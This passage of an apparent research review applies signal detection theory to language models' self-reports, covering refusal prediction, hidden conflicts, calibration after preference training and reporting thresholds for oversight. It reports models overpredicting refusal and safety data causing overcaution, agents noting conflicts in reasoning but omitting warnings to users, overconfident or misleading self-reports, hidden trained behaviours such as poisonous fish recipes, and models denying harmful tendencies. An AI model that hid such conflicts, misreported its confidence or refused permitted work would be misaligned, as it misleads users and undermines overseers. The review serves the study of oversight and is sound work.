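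Part of the shift is a preference for the word "Yes". Models trained only to favour that word shifted at least as much as the self-distilled models on the four benchmarks with yes-or-no answers. The self-distilled models shifted further on the other two, so they had learned something more general about acting. None of the six benchmarks includes questions about a model's own state, and it is unknown whether the shift would affect answers to questions about injected thoughts.

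### Can models predict their own refusals?

Internal conflict should be common near the refusal threshold, where the reasons to help and to refuse are nearly balanced. A model that could report this conflict would presumably also have some ability to predict whether it would refuse. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. The 300 requests, each with two paraphrases, covered ten sensitive topics and ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful.

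Here a hit is a refusal that the model correctly predicted, and a false alarm is a predicted refusal of a request that the model then answered. A negative $c$ means the model predicted refusal too readily.

| Model | d′ | c | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |

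Llama had the fewest correct predictions despite its high $d'$, because it predicted that it would refuse many requests that it then answered. Its published figures are not quite consistent. The $d'$ and $c$ imply false alarms on about 22% of the requests it answered, but it wrongly predicted its behaviour on 31% of the requests it consistently answered. A $d'$ of around 2.8 would fit better.

Sonnet 4 also overpredicted refusal, with 60 false alarms and only three misses. Harmlessness training would encourage models to say they will refuse, and two of the four models said so too often. That fits the idea that training moves each answer towards the safe-sounding one, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 slightly underpredicted refusal.

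#### What happens near the boundary

The high overall $d'$ values come largely from easy cases. To find the hard ones, Gondil grouped requests by how often each model refused them. For requests a model sometimes refused, $d'$ was between 0.5 and 2.1, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 for requests it treated consistently. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, from 1.78 on requests it consistently answered to 0.51 on those it usually answered.

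With three versions of each request, "usually answered" normally means that the model answered two and refused one, so predicting an answer every time would be right 67% of the time. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were somewhat more accurate than that, at 75.0% and 77.8%, but GPT-5.2 reached only 66.0% and Llama 55.6%. For requests that the models usually refused, GPT-5.2 and Llama did about as well as a constant guess.

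Gondil found almost no requests with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and took this as a sign that models are rarely ambivalent. But with three versions, almost the only possible rates are zero, one third, two thirds and one, none of which falls in that range. Sampling each request 50 times might reveal many evenly balanced cases.

Gondil argues that the fall in sensitivity isn't strictly a failure of introspection, because nobody can reliably predict a choice that varies from one attempt to the next. But a model with good access to its own conflict could still say that it might go either way. The closest thing to such a report in this study was a confidence rating from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2 gave the top rating to 87% of its predictions overall and 80% of its wrong ones, so it was only slightly less confident when it was wrong.

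These results cover little of what a report of internal conflict would require. The model made its prediction in a separate conversation, before the state that produced the refusal existed. It may have based the prediction on how harmful the request looked and what it knew about AI models in general. A useful control would ask each model to predict the others' refusals. If GPT-5.2 could predict Sonnet 4.5's refusals as well as Sonnet 4.5 could, there would be no reason to think Sonnet 4.5 had special access to its own workings. Even a perfect prediction of refusal would not show whether the model had conflicting aims when it refused.

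### Do models say when their aims conflict?

The most direct evidence comes from conflicts that researchers write into the prompt. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two instructions of equal authority to adopt incompatible personas. The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses when asked whether the instructions were compatible, but in only 22% when carrying out a task. Another 36% of the task responses mentioned some tension without calling the instructions incompatible, and 42% didn't mention the problem. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap, acknowledging the conflict nearly every time it was asked but rarely otherwise.

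The gap makes it unlikely that the models just fail to recognise conflicts. It doesn't fully establish a high threshold for mentioning them, because the direct question may have prompted the models to look for a conflict they hadn't registered. It may also have encouraged them to say there was one. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to know how often models claim a conflict when the instructions are compatible.

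Two other projects use controls of this kind. *ConInstruct* (2025) includes instructions without conflicts and counts how often a model wrongly detects a conflict and asks for unnecessary clarification. It found that models, especially proprietary ones, were good at detecting conflicting constraints when asked to. When the task was to follow the instructions, Claude models responded to conflicts more often as their number grew, though far from always. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) has models check for instructions that conflict with higher-priority ones, and measures correct detections and unnecessary warnings. The same approach would work for reports of internal conflict.

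A model can also write about a conflict in its reasoning and leave it out of its answer. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) fed agents corrupted results from a search tool and a code-running tool. When the agents adopted the corrupted content, they warned the user in only 4.2% of final answers. In such runs with the code tool, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning 88 to 96% of the time, and often mentioned the correct value too. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite mentioned a conflict in 62.8% of its available reasoning summaries for the search tool, but none of the matching answers warned the user.

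In these runs the models had already put the information into words, so a failure to detect the conflict can't explain the missing warnings. But the conflict was between pieces of evidence, not between aims, and harmlessness training is not an obvious cause, because warning someone about a bad search result isn't a strange claim about the model itself and should count as safe behaviour. Training that rewards complete, confident answers may be a better explanation. Harmlessness training might even encourage some reports of conflict. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5 as raising concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation than previous models did.

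Research on conflicts between values mostly measures choices. According to the review in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), models show structured priorities, but these depend on how researchers elicit them. The paper's experiments assign a model a goal that it can protect only by causing harm, then compare its one-word choice with its actions over many steps. A choice shows which aim prevailed, but not how close the decision was or whether the model could have reported the conflict.

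In all these experiments, a model can find the conflict by reading the text, so it can report correctly without access to its internal state. Concept injection can avoid this problem. Researchers could add a moderate amount of the refusal direction while a model reads a harmless request, then ask whether anything had been pulling the model away from answering. They would remove the direction before asking, because it might otherwise make the model refuse to answer. Control trials would use the same text with no injection or a random one. Researchers could run the test on a released model and its helpful-only variant, with enough controls to measure false alarms, to find out whether the two versions differ in their threshold for reporting conflict or in their ability to detect it.

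## Hedging and calibration after preference training

An outsider can rarely verify that a model was in conflict over a request. Its confidence is easier to check, because answers to factual questions can be marked right or wrong. A warning that the model may be mistaken is a hit when the answer is wrong and a false alarm when the answer is right. Training that raised the threshold for every kind of report about the model's own state should make such warnings rarer. Preference training often makes them rarer, but the main explanations do not involve harmlessness.

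### Calibration and its measures

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

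$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers and $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. It gets 42 of the first group (70%) and 24 of the second (60%) right. The first bin has a gap of 0.20 between confidence and accuracy and holds 60% of the answers, while the second has no gap, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12.

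A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is uninformative. Cacioli gives the example of a model that states 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but a user can't use its confidence to decide which answers to distrust. A second model is right on 80% of questions, and it states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.16, yet its confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly.

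Overconfidence can be solely a problem of threshold. Servajean and Servajean imagine someone who states 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. These numbers all sound certain at face value, but a listener who treats anything below 100% as a warning catches every error.

Researchers can read a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to the words of its answer, from a number or rating it states when asked, or from hedging phrases in ordinary text. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) counts phrases such as "highly likely" and "doubt that" as hedges. The three sources can disagree. Counting hedges is a poor way to measure calibration, because in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model trained for better calibration hedged less on a set of competition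 mathematics problems than either comparison model.

### Why base models start out calibrated

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were true and used the probability of "true" as a measure of confidence. This confidence was often a good guide to accuracy. In its GPT-4 technical report a year later, OpenAI found that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning.

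Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. Pretraining penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to answers that are right 70% of the time, and the remaining 10% to a single alternative. Its average penalty is 0.76. Lowering its confidence to 70% would reduce the penalty to 0.61, the lowest possible value. Training therefore pushes the model toward a simple rescaling of its probabilities whenever that would lower the penalty.

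Calibration in this sense does not prevent errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to invent answers to at least a fifth of birthday questions. A model that instead says "I don't know" has moved away from the distribution of its training text, so losing some of this calibration can be an improvement.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) examines the training objectives of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimization (DPO) and several related methods, and finds that none rewards a model for stating accurate probabilities. Adding a safety constraint doesn't change this, because the constraint limits what the model does but not how confident it says it is. A model can therefore be both safe and badly calibrated. On this argument, harmlessness training doesn't protect calibration,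 though it doesn't have to damage it either.

### Measurements on recent models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but tripled expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the questions in the chat format raised ECE to 0.22. The increase varied widely across models, with ECE rising from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B.

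The researchers also asked the models directly how confident they were. The table shows the six models' average ECE, calculated from the published results.

| Source of the confidence | Base models | Post-trained models in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer option | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of calling the answer true | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Rating from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

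The high values in the lower rows are partly due to the test's design. The models rated all four options for each question, and only one option was correct. A model that gave 86% confidence to every option would have an ECE of 0.61, so the post-trained models seem to have given high confidence to almost any answer they were shown. However, the base models' stated percentages were already poorly calibrated, so post-training doesn't explain all of the error.

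Part of the overconfidence depends on whether the answer appears to be the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer either as the model's reply or as something the user had written. When the answer appeared as the model's, average confidence was 16 percentage points higher as measured by the probability of "true", 18 points higher in stated percentages and 27 points higher on the verbal scale. Presenting a model's answer as the user's is therefore a simple way to reduce overconfidence. Reporting an anomaly also requires a model to find fault with its own processing, so a similar bias could make such reports less likely, but this experiment tested only factual answers.

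#### Which stage does the damage

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested OLMo 2 after each training stage on trivia questions with free-text answers, and found that every stage left it worse calibrated than the base model. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data using different methods. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

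The two results on SFT conflict, probably because the training data were so different. The Qwen model was trained on correct answers to the kinds of questions in the test, so SFT worked much like pretraining. Ordinary SFT trains a model to imitate fluent answers from writers who may know things the model does not.

DPO was also the step that made Olmo's reports of injected concepts informative. If DPO makes factual confidence less accurate, the same training step can improve one kind of self-report and damage another.

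A higher ECE can mean either that confidence has become less informative or only that it is too high. In Cacioli's data, post-training barely changed how well Llama-3-8B's word probabilities separated right from wrong answers (AUROC 0.847 in the base version and 0.833 in the post-trained one). In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, however, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to state their confidence and found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the AUROC as well as raising the ECE. A model's probabilities may therefore keep information about its errors that its stated confidence loses.

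#### Stated confidence in commercial models

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. ECE ranged from 0.08 for GPT-5.2 to 0.17 for Qwen3-30B. These values are not comparable with those in the table, because each model rated only the answer it had chosen. The developers of the two commercial models have not released base versions, so the results can't show how much post-training contributed to their ECE.

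Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. It was right on 78% of all questions, so its claims of certainty carried almost no information. If we count any rating below 100 as a report of doubt, Gemini expressed doubt about roughly 35% of its wrong answers and 31% of its right ones, a $d'$ of about 0.1. Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 for the same model, but these figures limit the AUROC for pooled answers to about 0.6. They averaged over three datasets, which may explain some of the discrepancy but probably not all.

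Asking for a rating from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 made the ratings more informative in every model. By Dai and Wang's measure, the share of available information captured by GPT-5.2's ratings rose from 0.92 to 0.95. Some of the models' apparent lack of doubt is therefore an effect of the scale.

Some recent models decline to answer far more often than older ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of them, and gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 24% and 22%, but errors fell from 75% to 26%. If the newer model had about the same knowledge as the older one and had declined at random, its accuracy would have dropped to about 12%. It seems to have declined mostly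 where it would have been wrong, which takes sensitivity to its likely errors as well as a lower threshold for declining.

### Why training removes doubt

Leng and colleagues traced overconfidence partly to reward models, the networks that score answers in place of human raters during RLHF. They first compared two models before and after preference training, one trained with PPO (a common reinforcement learning algorithm) and the other with DPO. The models' confidence ratings were spread over much of a 0 to 10 scale before this training and concentrated near the top afterwards.

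The researchers then took pairs of good and bad answers from a standard test for reward models and added random confidence scores. When two answers were identical except for the score, the reward models consistently rated the one with a score of 7 to 10 higher than the one with 0 to 3, even if the answer was bad. When the good answer had the low score and the bad answer had the high one, the reward models rated the bad answer higher much more often than before. Training on such rewards gives a model an incentive to express high confidence regardless of whether its answer is right.

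This bias could plausibly come from human raters who dislike hedged answers, but Leng and colleagues tested reward models, not people. They note that reward model training data rarely include explicit confidence scores. The preference for high confidence scores must therefore have come from something related, perhaps the assured tone of the answers that raters liked.

Other factors could also contribute. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work on "preference collapse", in which optimizing for the preferred answer lowers the probability of reasonable alternatives. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds sycophancy, because when a model shifts its confidence to agree with the user, that confidence no longer reflects how likely the model is to be right.

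#### The grading argument

Kalai and colleagues blame the way the field grades models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing has a higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. A model with a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions can expect 30 points if it always guesses, but gets none if it always admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

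They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some target $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for an answer, which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 0.75, each error costs three points. (The paper gives the cost as two, which does not match its formula.) A guess with a 30% chance of being right would then lose 1.8 points on average, while an answer with a 90% chance would gain 0.6.

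The SimpleQA results show how much the ranking depends on the grading. The last three columns give each model's score per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | One point off per error | Three points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

The older model does better only when errors are not penalized. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody told the models about a penalty, and they might have declined more often if someone had.

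The argument explains why developers who pursue high benchmark scores end up with models that guess, but it explains overconfident ratings less well. A benchmark that counts only correct answers doesn't score confidence ratings, so a model could guess on every question and say it was guessing without losing points. The bias in reward models accounts for the inflated ratings more directly.

### Training that restores calibration

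Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on answers with confidence scores attached, so that it prefers high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above the average and the model stated 90% confidence, the reward increases by 0.8. If the answer scores one point below the average, the same confidence reduces the reward by 0.8, whereas a stated confidence of 20% would increase it by 0.6.

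Both methods gave a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than ordinary PPO in Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, with similar or better accuracy. The best-documented gain was on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where PPO-M reduced Llama's ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7. Both methods rely on the reward model's score for an answer and don't check whether the answer is true, so they can teach a model to be confident in answers that score well even if they are false.

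More recent methods reward accurate confidence directly, in tasks where a program can check the answer. A suitable penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence matches the chance of being right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, and stating 100% gives 0.30. *CALIBER* (2026) applies calibration rewards to models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, asking them for a confidence rating before and after they reason.

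A developer can also recover calibration without retraining the chat model. Tan and colleagues had the chat model write an answer and then used its base model to score the words. On trivia questions, this reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.21 to 0.03 for OLMo 2 7B. On harder question sets, ECE stayed between about 0.16 and 0.32. The method works only if the base model is well calibrated, so it would not help with injected concepts, where base models answer yes about equally often with and without an injection.

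### How post-training changes the use of evidence

Overconfidence is one case of a wider problem, in which a model's answer fails to reflect information that the network holds. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions and found that this problem was worse after post-training for judgements of AI authorship but less severe for negated statements.

Some of the authorship judgements were worse than chance, with human texts getting stronger evidence for "AI" than AI texts did. A change in threshold can't cause that, because it shifts the answers to all texts in the same direction and leaves their order unchanged.

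Negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", show the opposite change. The base version of Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model, called nearly all of them false, and its underlying preference for answering "true" was stronger for false statements than for true ones ($d'$ = −0.88). After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), $d'$ reached 4.54, the highest value the test could measure. A probe separated true from false statements perfectly in both versions, so the base model already had the information but couldn't yet use it in its answers.

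Laubrock also tested how the models used a stated base rate. Some prompts said that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and others said 80%. This changes the prior odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal observer would multiply the odds of answering "AI" by 16 for every text. The base models responded too weakly, multiplying the odds by between 1.2 and 4 on average. Five of the six post-trained models responded too strongly, multiplying the odds by factors from about 39 to more than 50,000. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, underused the base rate as much as its base model had.

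The overreaction partly reflects general overconfidence, since the post-trained models also gave more extreme odds for the texts themselves. Relative to how much the odds varied from text to text, the base rate's influence grew in five of the six families, but by much less than the raw factors suggest. When Laubrock repeated the test on three families and changed the wording to name the share of human texts first, the pattern held but the overreaction shrank.

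The same change to the stated base rate in an injection experiment would probably move a chat model's threshold much further than its base model's. In Laubrock's data, this method mostly worked as intended. The criterion moved in all 14 comparisons in which the answers varied enough to measure, while $d'$ changed clearly in only three.

#### What a few examples can do

Laubrock searched the SFT data of OLMo 2 and Apertus to find out why post-training had improved the models' ability to judge whether a statement was true but worsened their ability to judge whether an AI had written a text. Both datasets contained thousands of requests for the first kind of judgement and none for the second.

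To test this causally, Laubrock fine-tuned the base OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements of news texts. Adding these examples raised $d'$ from −0.06 to 2.18 on a separate set of newspaper texts but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on short chat messages. The model had learned to use features that mark AI writing in news, but in chat messages those features were more typical of human writing. The experiment did not reproduce the damage from OLMo 2's official post-training, so its cause remains uncertain.

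Reports of internal disturbances may depend on training data in the same way. Ordinary post-training data probably don't contain verified answers to questions about a model's activations, but they can contain many stock denials of inner states. A model could learn from these denials to answer such questions without using the evidence it has. Adding verified examples might correct that, though the chat messages show that the fix could fail on a different kind of disturbance.

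### Doubts about facts and doubts about the self

Preference training often makes a model sound overconfident on factual questions, while post-training can add disclaimers to its answers about itself, like those in Mythos 5.1's welfare interviews. This is more evidence against a single caution setting, since a general reluctance to make claims would increase hedging on both kinds of question.

Reward models seem to score confident answers higher, and a firm denial such as "I have no internal states" sounds confident while avoiding a strange claim about the self. The bias that Leng and colleagues found might therefore strengthen trained denial even without safety examples. A firm denial would score higher than a tentative "I may be noticing something", regardless of which was more accurate. Nobody has shown that reward models score answers about injected concepts this way, but researchers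 could test this with pairs of such answers that differ only in firmness.

More hedging would not necessarily produce better reports. Preference pairs that favoured tentative answers did not help models detect injected concepts. A disclaimer in nearly every answer carries no more information than a confidence rating of 100 on nearly every question. Confidence is informative when it changes, as when Qwen2.5-7B's ratings dropped after Ferrara altered its computation without changing its answer.

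#### The missing experiment

None of these results isolates harmlessness training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base models with finished ones, and Leng and colleagues studied preference training in general. There seems to be no published study that varies only the harmlessness data and measures calibration.

Studies that vary safety data measure outcomes other than calibration. *Safety Tax* (2025) added safety training to reasoning models and found fewer harmful answers but lower accuracy on reasoning tasks. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) found that simply adding more safety data made models overcautious and less helpful. Neither result shows how calibration changed. For example, if confidence fell by the same amount as accuracy, calibration would stay the same.

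*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a more suitable pair of models, GPT-4o and a helpful-only version whose training data left out safety-related requests that ended in refusal. The researchers were studying how training on incorrect answers leads to broader misbehaviour, but the same pair could be used to study calibration. The comparison would be imperfect because the helpful-only version was also trained with a reward model that favoured answering every request, which could itself teach the model to answer when it should admit ignorance.

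A cleaner test would be to ask ordinary factual questions of the Olmo versions trained without the safety pairs or on the safety pairs alone. This would show whether safety pairs affect ECE and the AUROC of stated confidence. If calibration worsened just as much without the safety pairs, preference training in general would be the more likely cause.

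## Which threshold oversight needs

If harmlessness training makes a model report fewer disturbances, the change may be good or bad, depending on how much missed disturbances and false alarms harm the people who read the reports. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, recommends using decision analysis to fit the threshold to the situation and purpose. The calculation is simple once we know how rare disturbances are and how much worse it is to miss one than to raise a false alarm. For language models, both numbers are mostly unknown and differ between readers.

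### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Suppose a model has some evidence that something is wrong in its processing and has to answer yes or no. The expected cost of a yes is the probability that nothing is wrong times the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of a no is the probability that something is wrong times the cost of a miss. The model should therefore say yes when

$$\frac{P(\text{anomaly}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{no anomaly}\mid\text{evidence})} > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

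By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left are the odds before the evidence came in, $p/(1-p)$, times the likelihood ratio. Here $p$ is the base rate of anomalies, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is with an anomaly than without one. The model should say yes when the likelihood ratio exceeds

$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

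Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, trace this formula to 1954 work on signal detection. Their version also counts the benefits of correct answers, so the cost of a miss here means the full difference in value between catching an anomaly and missing it.

If the two evidence curves are normal and equally wide, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is zero at the midpoint between the peaks and rises by $d'$ for every standard deviation to the right. The best criterion is therefore

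$$c = \frac{\ln\beta}{d'}$$

Oversight needs a higher threshold when anomalies are rare and a lower one when missing an anomaly would do serious harm. Landy's chapter *Signal Detection Theory* gives airport baggage screening as a case where these two considerations conflict. Few suitcases contain a weapon, which favours a high threshold, but missing one could be disastrous, which favours a low one. Landy adds that people are bad at choosing a threshold when one outcome is much rarer than the other, so it's risky to leave the choice to intuition.

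Poor detection makes the best threshold more extreme. With $\beta$ at 10, the best $c$ is 1.3 for a model with a $d'$ of 1.81, but 4.6 for one with a $d'$ of 0.5. At 4.6, the second model would almost never report an anomaly, which would be right because its evidence is too weak to outweigh the low odds of one. A very high threshold can therefore suit a model that detects little, even if it would waste the ability of a model that detects more.

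### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and were not measured on a deployed system. They use a $d'$ of 1.81 and two thresholds taken from the refusal ablation results for Gemma3-27B. The cautious setting has a hit rate of 10.8% and a false alarm rate of 0.12%. That false alarm rate is calculated by assuming that only the threshold differs between the settings. The less cautious setting has a hit rate of 63.8% and a false alarm rate of 7.3%. In the example, a developer checks 100,000 episodes, of which 100 contain a real anomaly.

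| | Cautious setting | Readier setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real anomalies found | 11 | 64 |
| Real anomalies missed | 89 | 36 |
| False alarms | 120 | 7,300 |
| Share of reports that are real | 8% | 0.9% |

The setting that reports more readily finds 53 more anomalies but also raises almost 7,200 more false alarms. It's better only if missing one anomaly does more harm than about 135 false alarms. At a base rate of 1% instead of 0.1%, that number falls to about 13.

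This break-even point hardly depends on the cautious setting's false-alarm rate, which nobody has measured precisely. If that rate were zero, the break-even point would rise only from 135 to 138. It depends much more on the readier setting's false-alarm rate, and would be about 55 if that rate were 3% and about 260 if it were 14%.

For a developer at the break-even point, the formula gives a best $c$ of 1.1, which is between the two settings. At that threshold, the developer would find 42 anomalies with about 2,200 false alarms and reduce the total cost by about 17%. The next table shows the best threshold for other costs, with the same $d'$ and a base rate of 0.1%.

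| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Anomalies found out of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 28 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 36 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 82 | 18,300 |
| 10,000 | −1.3 | 99 | 64,300 |

On these assumptions, the cautious setting would be ideal if a miss were about 21 times as bad as a false alarm, and the setting that reports more readily if a miss were about 370 times as bad.

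### What errors cost each reader

| Reader | A false alarm | A miss |
|---|---|---|
| User | Distrusts a good answer, or believes a false claim about the model's inner life | Relies on a faulty answer |
| Developer running automatic checks | Pays for another automatic check, or an engineer's time | Lets a fault into a released model |
| Auditor | Spends hours or days on a false lead | Clears a model with a hidden problem |
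| Welfare assessor | Restricts harmless work, or diverts concern from where it is needed | Allows possible harm to continue |

Users usually gain the least from a low threshold for reporting unusual internal states. They can't inspect the network, and they can do little with a vague statement that something feels wrong. A warning that a particular fact may be wrong is more useful, since they can look it up. A user might therefore want a high threshold for reports of anomalies and a lower one for reports of doubt about specific facts.

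The cost of a false alarm to a developer depends on who or what checks it. A second program can check a flagged transcript for very little money, so even thousands of false alarms may be tolerable. If an engineer checks every flag, each false alarm might cost a hundred times as much, and the same model would need a much stricter threshold.

Auditors also tend to study models and situations that already look suspicious, so the base rate of anomalies should be higher in their cases than in ordinary traffic. If it is ten times higher, a miss needs to be only about a tenth as harmful to justify the readier setting. An auditor may reasonably want that setting even if a false lead is a much bigger problem for them than for a developer.

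Welfare assessors can't confidently fill in the formula. They disagree about whether models have interests at all, so they also disagree about the base rate and how bad a miss would be, and no later test will settle whether a particular report of distress was true. Assessors can still calculate the best threshold under several sets of assumptions and see how much it changes. But they need to know the model's false-alarm rate to interpret its reports, and they have no agreed control condition, with suffering known to be absent, in which to measure it.

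### Invented reports and ignored alarms

A model that reports readily may produce false reports that are detailed and convincing. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested reporting adapters on versions of Qwen3-14B with seven different hidden behaviours, such as giving poisonous recipes only for fish. An adapter that earlier researchers had trained on many other models described some of these behaviours well and missed others completely. When it missed a behaviour, more than 95% of the model's answers described one the model did not have. An adapter trained for the specific model roughly halved the rate of invented reports. For an auditor, a specific false report can be worse than a vague one, because it sends the investigation in the wrong direction.

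The rate of false confessions also varies between models. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four traits it had not been trained to have, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5 to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 0 to 2.5%. Each rate comes from only 40 questions, and some of Llama's confessions may have been accurate, since ordinary models sometimes invent citations. An auditor who followed up every confession would still waste far more time on Llama than on Qwen.

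Human inspectors have shown a similar spread. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had technicians check them for cracks. Swets and colleagues recount that the technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%, because nobody had told them what threshold to use. Unless developers deliberately set a threshold for self-reports, it will likewise depend on what the training data rewarded.

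The formula also assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, however many there are. This assumption fails once there are more alarms than people can investigate. Swets and colleagues describe this problem in detecting cracks in aircraft wings, which are so rare that even a fairly strict threshold can produce an unworkable number of false alarms.

Suppose the developer in the worked example has staff to review 1,000 reports. The readier setting would produce nearly 7,400, so the staff could review only a random 1,000 of them, which would contain about nine real anomalies. With the cautious setting, they would find 11 by reviewing only 131 reports. The readier setting could do even worse in practice, because reviewers who find nothing in more than 99% of reports may stop reading them carefully.

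When capacity is fixed, it makes sense to catch as many anomalies as possible within that limit. A threshold that produced about 1,000 reports would catch around 30 of the 100 anomalies, nearly three times as many as either setting.

### Rare, serious faults and cheap follow-up

Aircraft wing inspection also offers an argument for a low reporting threshold. A missed crack can kill many people, while a false alarm takes a plane out of service, which is expensive but recoverable. If a model's reports could reveal a fault as serious, such as a hidden tendency to sabotage its work, a developer should accept many false alarms to catch it.

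Existing models also seem to lean towards denial on this kind of question. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would behave in described situations. The models underestimated their own rate of harmful behaviour by 0.19 on average, on a scale where 1 means always, and by 0.42 on PropensityBench, a test of harmful tendencies. On two of the tests, they nearly always denied that they would behave harmfully. Asking about AI assistants in general instead of the model itself removed most of the underestimate.

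However, the model's predictions of its own behaviour barely correlated with what it did (+0.04), and the best of the indirect questions raised the correlation only to +0.22. The indirect questions therefore seem to have corrected a bias without revealing much self-knowledge. If so, a lower threshold would produce more confessions from these models, but few of them would be informative.

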